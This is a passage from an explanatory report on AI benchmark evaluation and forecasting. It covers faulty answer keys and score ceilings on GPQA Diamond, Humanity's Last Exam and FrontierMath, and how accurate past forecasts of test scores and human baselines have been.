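But an evaluator has to send private questions to the developer's computers to test a model on them. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, refused to expose its private set on those terms. Secrecy also fails if a developer owns the questions, as OpenAI owns many of those in FrontierMath.

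An evaluator can deal with the remaining causes by recording the exam version, tools, token limit, number of attempts, marking model and treatment of refusals, and keeping them the same for every model. For tests with search, Wang and colleagues recommend giving all models the same closed collection of documents instead of the live web. When a setting has to change, the evaluator can rerun last year's model with the new setting. If its score also rises by five points, the new setting caused that rise.

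## Faulty questions and the highest score a test allows

A model that answers every sound question correctly will still lose marks if the answer key contains mistakes. A test's ceiling is the highest score that a fully competent test-taker could expect, and the test becomes saturated as the leading models approach that score rather than 100%. A forecaster who ignores the ceiling may predict a score that nobody could get just by knowing the subject.

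Wrong answer keys are the simplest fault. For example, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found keys that treated percentage growth as linear. Some questions have several defensible answers, but the key allows only one. Grading software also sometimes rejects a correct answer because of its format. Artificial Analysis (2026) improved its grading of several tests, including HLE, in August, and scores rose slightly.

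An able test-taker loses the whole point when the answer key is wrong, and matches the key about half the time when two answers are equally defensible. If a fraction *f* of the questions are faulty, and an able test-taker matches the key on a fraction *m* of those, the highest score the test allows is 1 − *f*(1 − *m*).

Most tests have some faults. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the listed answers are wrong across ten standard test sets, and that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. The model's developers also audited Arabic tests and removed 5.3% of the questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6% for a test on culture to 18.2% for a medical test.

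### GPQA Diamond's ceiling

According to LabIndex, a site that collects information on AI tests, Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of GPQA Diamond's questions are invalid, with a best guess of about 8%, and puts the highest achievable score at about 95%. LabIndex doesn't explain how Epoch AI checked the questions. The table shows what a perfect test-taker would score on the 198 questions, depending on how many are faulty and in what way.

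| Faulty questions | All have wrong keys | Half wrong keys, half with two defensible answers | All have two defensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (5%) | 94.9% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| 16 (8%) | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.0% |
| 20 (10%) | 89.9% | 92.4% | 94.9% |

Two other checks turned up fewer suspicious questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to rank 19,164 test questions by how suspect their answer keys looked. It flagged six of the 165 from GPQA Diamond, or 3.6%, slightly below the rate for the whole collection. Geneticists could easily disagree about one of the six. It asks which of four data-handling problems in genomics most often cause errors that are hard to spot. The keyed answer is the third and fourth, while the leading alternative adds the second, a mix-up over how files label chromosomes.

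*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) found two Diamond questions on which all seven of its model runs chose the same answer, but the key gave a different one. The key may still be right, because models can share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. The researchers checked three suspicious questions by hand. For one, independent evidence suggested that the key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice, which wouldn't affect anyone who knew the answer.

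A score above the ceiling is a warning sign, because the model must have matched the answer key on questions where knowing the subject doesn't help. It may have seen the answers or learned to guess what question writers tend to think. Gemini 4 Argon's 96.4% is about 191 correct answers. If 16 questions are faulty and Argon got all 182 sound ones right, it also matched the key on nine of the 16. That would be hard to explain if all 16 keys were wrong. But if each of those questions had two defensible answers, we would expect about eight matches by luck, so Argon's score isn't suspicious by itself. A score of 99% would be suspicious, because the model would need at least 14 matches out of 16, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening by luck.

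The estimate of the ceiling can also be wrong. A blog post from NYU, where researchers built GPQA, proposed a ceiling of 74%, the rate at which experts agreed with the answer key, and advised against reading higher scores purely as improvement at answering hard science questions. But experts sometimes disagree with a correct key because they made a mistake, so this method underestimates the ceiling. The 74% also applies to the wider GPQA set. The Diamond questions should have a higher ceiling because GPQA's creators selected them for expert agreement.

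### Small gaps between high scores

Even if the answer key had no errors, 198 questions would be too few to separate models that score in the mid-nineties. For a score of 94%, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 198), or about 1.7 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±3.3 points. On the final leaderboard from Vals AI, first and third place are only 0.75 points apart, or about one and a half questions. Google's own score for the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more than a point lower than Vals AI's, a larger gap than the one between first and third place.

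Since every model answers the same questions, it's fairer to compare two models only on the questions where their results differ. Suppose the first model alone gets six questions right, and the second alone gets two right. The first leads by four questions, but eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time.

If the highest score GPQA Diamond allows is 96%, any score above roughly 93% is within the margin of error of that maximum. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2% in December 2025, so around then the test probably stopped being much use for ranking the best models. Epoch AI called the test "clearly saturated" in May 2026.

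HLE, the exam by Phan and colleagues, has 2,500 questions, so a model scoring near 50% has a margin of error of about two points. On Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam, one model counts as better than another only if their margins don't overlap. By that rule, five models with scores from 44.3% to 46.5% currently tie for second place.

### Why HLE's filter collected wrong answers

The specialists who tested GPQA's questions were more likely to disagree with the question writer if the answer key was wrong, so their testing tended to remove faulty questions. HLE's filter kept questions when models' answers didn't match the key. This tended to keep faulty questions, because a model that knows the true answer won't match a wrong key, and neither will a model that makes an unrelated mistake.

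The effect can be large. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions to HLE had wrong keys, which is close to the average that *Jais 3* cites for standard tests, that would be 2,100 questions. If all of them were among the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, then about 16% of those 13,000 had wrong keys before any expert reviewed them. In this example, the filter rejects 84% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones.

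The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Every attempt was a separate question.** Phan and colleagues counted attempts, and some may have been new versions of a question that had already failed.
- **The starting error rate was 3%.** Nobody measured it, and people writing obscure questions for prize money may make more mistakes than that.
- **Every faulty question survived.** A model sometimes makes the same mistake as the writer. If that removed a fifth of the faulty questions, their share would be 13%.

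Expert review should then have lowered the share of faulty questions. If reviewers accepted faulty questions half as often as sound ones, the share would fall from 16% to about 9%. But they may have done worse than that, given the five-minute limit on checking solutions.

Screening questions with stronger models raises the share that have wrong answer keys. If today's models had failed on only 5,000 of the 70,000 submissions, the same 2,100 questions with wrong keys would make up 42% of those kept. Anyone who builds a new exam this way will therefore need to check the answers much more carefully than HLE's organisers did.

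### What the audits of HLE found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), using outside experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of the questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

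HLE's organisers had already audited it themselves. Experts checked 300 questions, the organisers removed or revised others with similar problems, such as answers that relied on rounded numbers, and experts then checked another 300. The question writers could reply to objections. From this, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. With only 300 questions, the margin of error is about four points.

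After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers ran a new review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. They estimated the disagreement rate at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 30% may therefore come from how many experts have to agree. The organisers give a good reason for using several experts. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter.

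They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which other people can't easily look up. This is a weaker defence. Such an answer may be right, but if no outside expert can confirm it, nobody can tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong.

The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by Alibaba researchers. Outside experts judged each of the 2,500 questions and its answer, and several frontier models tried each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then approved only 668 questions without changes. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and the in-house experts settled on final versions of another 1,143. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

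Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of them corrected a wrong key. The models' results give a better idea of how many questions had a changed text or answer. On those questions, GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38.04 points, while on the full text-only exam it gained 9.95 points. If the other questions contributed nothing to the gain, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models in the table.

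This is well above the organisers' 15.4%, partly because Zhai and colleagues also repaired faults such as garbled formulas, which an able reader might have worked out. Some of their changes are also debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second, usually smaller model draft text for it to accept or reject. The question asks what share of the draft the main model will accept if both models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because chips can round numbers differently in the drafting and checking steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test could defend the original.

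Models helped to find the errors and sometimes suggested corrections, so the new key may favour answers that models give, which would raise scores. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions and about 24% on the unchanged ones. But we would expect the repaired questions to be easier even if every correction was right, because a question with a wrong key could pass HLE's filter without being hard.

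If 26% of HLE's questions had real faults and an able test-taker never matched the old key on them, the ceiling would be 74%. If the test-taker matched the old key on 20% of the faulty questions, as the best models did, it would be 79%. The organisers' figure of 15.4% implies a ceiling of about 85% or slightly more. The 689 uncertain questions could lower any of these ceilings.

So the top score of 54.8% probably leaves at least twenty points to gain, and HLE isn't saturated. The estimates also make the ceiling a less likely explanation for the slow rise in HLE scores during 2026, since a logistic curve with an 80% ceiling had projected a score of 72% for November.

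Faulty questions seem to distort models' scores more than their ranking. All seven models in Zhai and colleagues' table gained between 8 and 12 points on the full exam, and none overtook another, although the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from seven points to five.

The faulty questions could also help detect leaked answers. A model that has memorised the answer key should match more of its wrong answers, while a model that has only got better at the subject shouldn't. In this audit, the best models matched the original key on about 20% of the faulty questions, and the weakest on 8%. Memorisation could explain this, but the best models may also have been better at reading garbled formulas. Anyone with the list of changes could find out which by looking only at the questions where the key's answer was wrong.

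### How FrontierMath changed

FrontierMath didn't require that models fail a problem before it was included, and mathematicians reviewed each one, but the set still had a lot of errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After human review, it released a new version in June. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

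If a third of the old problems had answers that no correct solution would match, correct solutions could score at most about 67% on the old version. The top score of 94% in September 2026 would almost certainly have been impossible on that version. If the 40% from the end of 2025 was a score on the old version, as the date suggests, the same model might have scored about 60% on a corrected one (0.40/0.67). The improvement would then be closer to 34 points than 54, which is still very large.

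Errors like these may be easier to find now that models can solve most of the problems. When several models reach the same unexpected answer, a mathematician has a reason to spend hours rechecking the answer key. But if people use models to help correct the key, it will be a less independent check on those models, so the human review matters.

### Repairing and replacing a test

HLE's organisers have also corrected their exam. They offered rewards for finding errors until March 2025, before settling on the final 2,500 questions. The revised version, HLE-Rolling, has since had a year of internal checks and comments from outside experts. Phan and colleagues say it is meant to give researchers a test to move to once models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling".

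The September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling corrected answer keys, which should raise a good model's score, and replaced easy questions with harder ones, which should lower it. A model that gets the same percentage on this version as on the earlier one may have gained ten points from the first change and lost ten from the second.

HLE-Diamond is a smaller alternative. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, 500 testing reasoning and 500 testing knowledge. Having fewer questions makes scores less precise, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points at a score of 50%, compared with 2.0 on the original exam. The loss of precision is worthwhile if the answer key is much better, since errors in the key would distort scores however many questions the exam had.

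HLE-Diamond counts for only 10% of the main index from Artificial Analysis, while coding and office work, such as automating tasks in business software, make up half. Artificial Analysis has moved GPQA Diamond to its legacy list, which also includes the original HLE.

### Forecasts two years ahead

Saturation makes many forecasts about an old test either trivial or almost certain to fail. Here are some hypothetical examples for December 2028.

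| Forecast for the best score | What would decide it |
|---|---|
| Above 95% on GPQA Diamond | Nothing, because it is already true |
| Above 99% on GPQA Diamond | Whether a model matches nearly all the faulty keys |
| Above 90% on the original HLE | Probably the same, since the ceiling appears to be below 90% |
| Above 70% on the original HLE | Mostly ability, if anyone still runs the test |
| Above 70% on "HLE" | Which version the judge picks |

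The fourth forecast is the only one whose result would reveal much about models, but it may never be tested fairly. Evaluators usually stop running a test once it's saturated. Vals AI's record for GPQA Diamond, for example, will stay at 95.45% however good models become. A bet that this leaderboard would pass 96% would have lost, even though two models have passed 96% in other evaluators' tests.

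Moving the forecast to a revised test keeps it informative but makes new scores hard to compare with past ones. If the best model scores 70% on HLE-Rolling in 2028, the difference from today's 54.8% on the original exam would reflect both progress and changes to the questions. As with a changed setting, evaluators can address this by also running some of today's models on the new version. Epoch AI has kept the old version of FrontierMath available, so an evaluator can still run one model on both. A forecaster can also say in advance what happens to the forecast if nobody is running the chosen version at the deadline.

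Epoch AI argues that the old way of designing an exam, with text-only questions that are quick to do, easy to grade and answerable by human experts but not by models, is now obsolete. It recommends dropping one of those conditions, for example by adding images or setting longer tasks, though such tests take more time and money to make. If developers follow that advice, the scores they announce in 2028 may come from tests that don't exist yet, and forecasters can't measure the highest possible scores on those tests today.

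## How accurate past forecasts of test scores have been

Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI test scores and later checked them against the results. Most of the forecasts were too low, some of them by a huge margin, and a few were too high. This record supports the expectation that scores will keep rising, though some of the misses reflect the same surprise and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.

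### Ways to score a forecast

The simplest measure of accuracy is the difference between the forecast and the result. For a group, people usually use the median, the middle forecast when all are ranked by size, because one extreme guess hardly changes it. If the median forecast is 40% and the score is 47%, the error is seven percentage points.

The median doesn't show how sure forecasters were, so they often add an interval, such as a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the result. One miss is little evidence of overconfidence, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss one time in five on average. But if only 60% of someone's 80% intervals contain the result over many questions, that person was overconfident and made the intervals too narrow.

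The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), but 0.30 by saying 100%.

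The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitical questions.

### Early forecasts on MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, ran one of the first contests in forecasting AI test scores. In August 2021, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores that any AI system would have by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of maths-contest problems that his research group had created, and 57.1% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The results were 50.3% and about 68%, and the forecasters had considered both very unlikely. Their forecasts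 were more accurate on two tests of image and video recognition, though slightly too high on one of these, which measures resistance to deliberately misleading images.

The forecast for MATH was 12.7%, far below the actual record of 50.3%. A model called Minerva had raised the record from about 7%, and its makers published the result on the day of the deadline. If they had published it a day later, the forecast would have been too high.

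The forecasts were wrong partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, thought a wider distribution might have saved his MMLU forecast but probably not his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid a separate group with a good track record about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, with no limit on the width. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that group's 2026 forecast.

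Forecasts for the following June were much better. Steinhardt had registered his own, and the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly.

By the time its question closed, the Metaculus crowd had become too optimistic about MATH. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a final median of 76.3% and a 25th percentile of 70.7%, but the result was 69.6%. The paper that set this record also described a method that added about ten points, but Steinhardt disqualified it because it used training data that his rules excluded. If he had counted it, the crowd's median would have been slightly too low.

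In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts debated their forecasts in teams. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to what later happened.

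| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is hardly a miss, but the superforecasters were too pessimistic on all four, partly because they hadn't kept up with the news. Minerva had just reached 50% on MATH, which the experts had apparently heard about, but in the first round the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%.

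The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, so this result doesn't show that experts are better forecasters in general. Few of the experts specialised in AI, and only five to nine of them answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the program.

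The same forecasters were too optimistic about carbon removal, expecting companies to be removing at least thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they actually were. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar split within AI. Of 111 questions that a foundation had commissioned from Metaculus, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd underestimated test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and it had no overall bias. The tendency to guess too low therefore seems to be specific to test scores.

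### How many surprises were there?

The superforecasters gave the four results in the tournament chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. The results weren't independent, because a model that reasons better will do better on all four. If one advance in AI would produce all of them or none, the superforecasters made one bad miss, and the chance of the whole set could be as high as that of its least likely member, 2.3%, or about one in 43. If the results had been independent, the chance would have been the product of the four, about one in 32,000, which would be a much worse miss.

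Correct forecasts on two benchmarks can come from a single correct guess. In 2023, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the record on MATH, so someone who correctly guessed how good the next big model would be got both questions right.

If the forecast errors on *n* tests all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent errors. With four tests and a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 independent errors.

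The studies also overlap. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both covered MATH and MMLU over the same few years, and most forecasts since then concern FrontierMath. The record may therefore contain only a few big surprises, including the sudden improvement in mathematics in 2022 and the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. In most of them, scores rose faster than forecast, which is good reason to adjust forecasts upward, but just one or two slow years would make the record look quite different.

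### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

FrontierMath has attracted more forecasts than any other recent exam. The table shows the best score on its first three tiers.

| Date | Best score | Model | Version of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | – | Original |
| December 2024 | About 24%, by OpenAI's own measurement | o3 | Original |
| April 2025 | 19%, by Epoch AI's measurement | o4-mini | Original |
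| August 2025 | 29% | Gemini 2.5 | Original |
| December 2025 | 40.7% | – | Original |
| Early 2026 | 50% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original |
| June 2026 | About 87% | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | Corrected |
| September 2026 | 94% | – | Corrected |

The June figure is from Digital Applied (2026), and the September figure is from Todd. Much of the jump in the first half of 2026 came from corrections to the exam. If about a third of the original problems were faulty, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would correspond to roughly 75% on the corrected version, and only about 12 of the 37 points gained by June would come from better models.

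OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't seem to explain its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could study in full and 42% of those Epoch AI had held back. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could study and 55% of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant.

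#### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best scores on five tests at the end of the year, and 421 took part. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Record at the time, with o3's score in brackets | Median forecast | Result |
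|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the four tests scored as percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of ten percentage points. The error was largest for Cybench, partly because many respondents thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. SWE-bench Verified was the only test where the median forecast was too high. Respondents had good reasons to expect a high score, such as the effort developers were putting into that test, and Epoch AI could not say for certain why scores stopped where they did.

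The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% above it afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled out. The later respondents also started from OpenAI's figure of about 24% for o3, whereas Epoch AI's best measurement of that model was 18.7%. A more accurate starting point would probably have made the overall forecast lower and less accurate.

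Other forecasters expected too much after o3. In early 2025, a small prediction market with 14 traders, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, gave a 59% chance that the best score would be at least 50%. The researcher who wrote Epoch AI's analysis had also expected a score clearly above 50%, and considered even 75% a reasonable guess. On Metaculus, 22 forecasters did much better on a question with the same title, with an estimate of 42.4%.

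#### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its first survey asked about FrontierMath, when the record score was 19%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the median forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and say that superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts'.

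| Group | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

When Murphy and colleagues published these numbers on 10 November 2025, the record was 29% and the experts' first forecast looked very accurate. Seven weeks later, that forecast was ten points too low. The AI Digest median would have looked eleven points too high in early November, but it ended up almost exactly right. The accuracy of a forecast for a fixed date depends heavily on whether a company releases its next model just before or just after that date.

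The longer-range forecasts have been far less accurate. By September 2026, the best score was already above the experts' median forecast for 2031. The typical expert's 75th percentile for 2031 was only 93%.

The experts' forecast for 2031 could still prove too high. Under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the institute will try to have models tested on the original set from April 2025. That set's ceiling is about 67%, so a score of 75% may be impossible however good models become.

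The panellists' written reasons help explain the low forecasts. Some thought that the fastest progress was already over and scores would soon level off, even though the score was still only 19%. Others doubted that companies could find enough good mathematical training data, or that language models could ever do advanced mathematics. The panellists with high forecasts, who were right about this exam, pointed out that reasoning models were new and that scores on other tests had risen fastest in the middle of the range.

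Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes two mistakes he made. He hadn't realized that going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He also assumed that the pace of progress would fall halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster trend continued.

Todd says he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which is 62 points below the actual score of 94%. He may have misremembered the date. LEAP did not ask for a forecast for the end of 2026, and a straight line between the experts' medians for 2026 and 2028 gives about 43% for that point. A forecast of 32% would then have been lower than most, yet Todd says he was more optimistic than most. If his forecast was for 1 January 2026, it was one point above the experts' median and about nine points below the actual score.

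He reports that his forecast was more clearly wrong for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. He predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group on the panel, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that some panellists expected much more, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

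### Were the forecasters too sure of themselves?

A forecaster can guess too low and still give a sensible interval. The AI Digest survey let people add 80% intervals to their forecasts, and Epoch AI counted how many contained the result.

| Question | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
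| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 57.7% |

The average for the five tests is 81%, almost exactly what it should be. But fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable interval, and those who did were probably the more careful ones. Everyone also predicted the same five results, so this is far weaker evidence than hundreds of separate intervals would be.

The median forecast for the companies' combined revenue was $16 billion a year, but they reached $30.4 billion. Even forecasters who were unusually optimistic about AI and well calibrated on its test scores were overconfident in their predictions of revenue growth.

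Overconfidence also makes some forecasts too high. Prieto found that when the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were too high, the result fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. Steinhardt thinks that most inexperienced forecasters don't realise how wide a 95% interval has to be. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts had better medians than the superforecasters but narrower intervals.

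The history of FrontierMath shows how wide a two-year forecast range needs to be. The typical LEAP expert gave a 50% range of 38% to 70% for January 2028, which looks wide, but models scored above 70% on the corrected exam within about a year. A realistic range in mid-2025 would have had to run from perhaps 30% to well over 90%, too wide for most people to find useful.

### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

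In October 2026 Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts by different groups. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and their error was slight. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what company leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen.

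There is strong support for the claim that most people guessed too low. Forecasts were too low for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and AI company revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. In the most extreme case, more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

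How the groups rank is less certain. LEAP's superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath, and only the public's were clearly lower. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters ranked behind experts on AI tests, but the comparison included few AI experts.

Placing company leaders in the same ranking is harder still, because they weren't answering the same questions. LEAP's panellists had to give a number for a named test on a fixed date, and they couldn't withdraw it afterwards. A company leader makes hundreds of public remarks about the future, and whoever scores them has to decide which ones count as forecasts. People tend to remember the remarks that were striking, especially if they came true. Most are also vague enough that people can dispute whether they came true, as with Mira Murati's prediction of "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks". The leaders' measured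 accuracy could therefore depend heavily on how generously the scorer interpreted their remarks and how many the scorer was willing to count.

Todd's rule of thumb is also more lenient toward company leaders than it sounds, since something that takes eighteen months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted. By the same measure, the experts did worse on FrontierMath. They expected models to take five and a half years to reach 75%, and on the corrected exam it took about one. So Todd is probably right that, on this exam, taking company leaders roughly at their word would have worked better than trusting the typical expert. But FrontierMath is a single case, and progress on it was unusually fast.

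The leaders' boldest forecasts aren't due yet. Murphy and colleagues say the leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average LEAP expert gave only a 23% chance to the panel's "rapid" scenario for 2030, the one closest to what the leaders describe. If these predictions turn out to be wrong, Todd's assessment of the leaders will look too generous.

Naam disputes that AI has outrun the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than well-known forecasts had projected, and that the gap is growing. One of the main forecasts he criticizes is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves extremely fast. Todd, by contrast, counts it among the most accurate forecasts, citing an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as it described. They disagree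 less than it seems, because Todd relies heavily on test scores and revenue, while Naam is writing about work that can't be graded automatically. Todd's evidence is more relevant to forecasts of exam scores.

The best way to find out who forecasts well would be to ask everyone the same short-term questions and score their answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent contests on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to the forecasters who do best. Developers usually talk about the same period. Company leaders could take part, and a few rounds would be better evidence of their judgement than any collection of their interviews.

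### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In December 2025, a small prediction market called *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* gave a 27% chance that AI would reach 85% on FrontierMath by 1 January 2027, and a more than 50% chance that this would happen in 2028 or later. Models passed 85% on the corrected exam by June 2026. A much larger group of 293 people made forecasts on Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved as "no" because its deadline came about six months too early.

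The Good Judgment Open question on Humanity's Last Exam closes on 18 December. Its first forecasters gave a 34% chance to a top score of 50–55%, 45% to 55–65% and 21% to 65–75%. Claude Fable 5 scored 46.8% in June, below all three ranges. Newer models have come out since, and the 54.8% score on Scale AI's leaderboard suggests it is quite possible that the final top score will fall in the lowest range.

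The Brier score also works for bands. The scorer calculates a squared error for each band and adds them up, so the total runs from 0 to 2.

| Final top score | Score of the first forecasters |
|---|---|
| 45–50% | 1.36 |
| 50–55% | 0.68 |
| 55–65% | 0.46 |

A forecast that spread the probability evenly over all seven bands would score 0.86. If the top score has stayed below 50%, the February forecasters will have done much worse than that, because they treated such a result as impossible. This would be a rare case of a crowd expecting too much from AI on an expert exam, similar to the exam organisers' prediction that models could pass 50% by the end of 2025.

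Researchers also test models on forecasting, and the Forecasting Research Institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the best model's score was 0.020 worse than the superforecasters'. The institute based its forecast on extending that trend.

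## How human baselines are measured

To claim that a model matches human experts on an exam, a developer needs the model's score and a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions under stated conditions. Evaluators measure the model's score fairly carefully, often over many runs, but the human score usually comes from one small study, and sometimes from a different set of questions. For GPQA alone, companies and websites quote expert scores of 65%, 70%, 74% and 81%.

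### What changes a human score

A human baseline depends most on who takes the test and whether the questions are in their specialty. Few chemists with PhDs could answer a graduate-level question on quantum computing, even with a search engine.

Time, tools and pay also affect human scores. A specialist given ten minutes may guess at an answer they could have calculated in an hour. People paid a flat fee have less reason to keep trying than people who earn a bonus for each correct answer.

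The number of people tested limits how precise the baseline can be. If specialists' true scores vary with a standard deviation of ten points (an invented figure), the average of five specialists' scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the average of forty has a standard error of about 1.6. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error, because the error comes from which specialists happened to take part.

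The same answers can also produce very different baselines. Suppose five specialists each answer 100 questions, with a 60% chance of getting each question right.

| Way of reporting the result | Human baseline |
|---|---|
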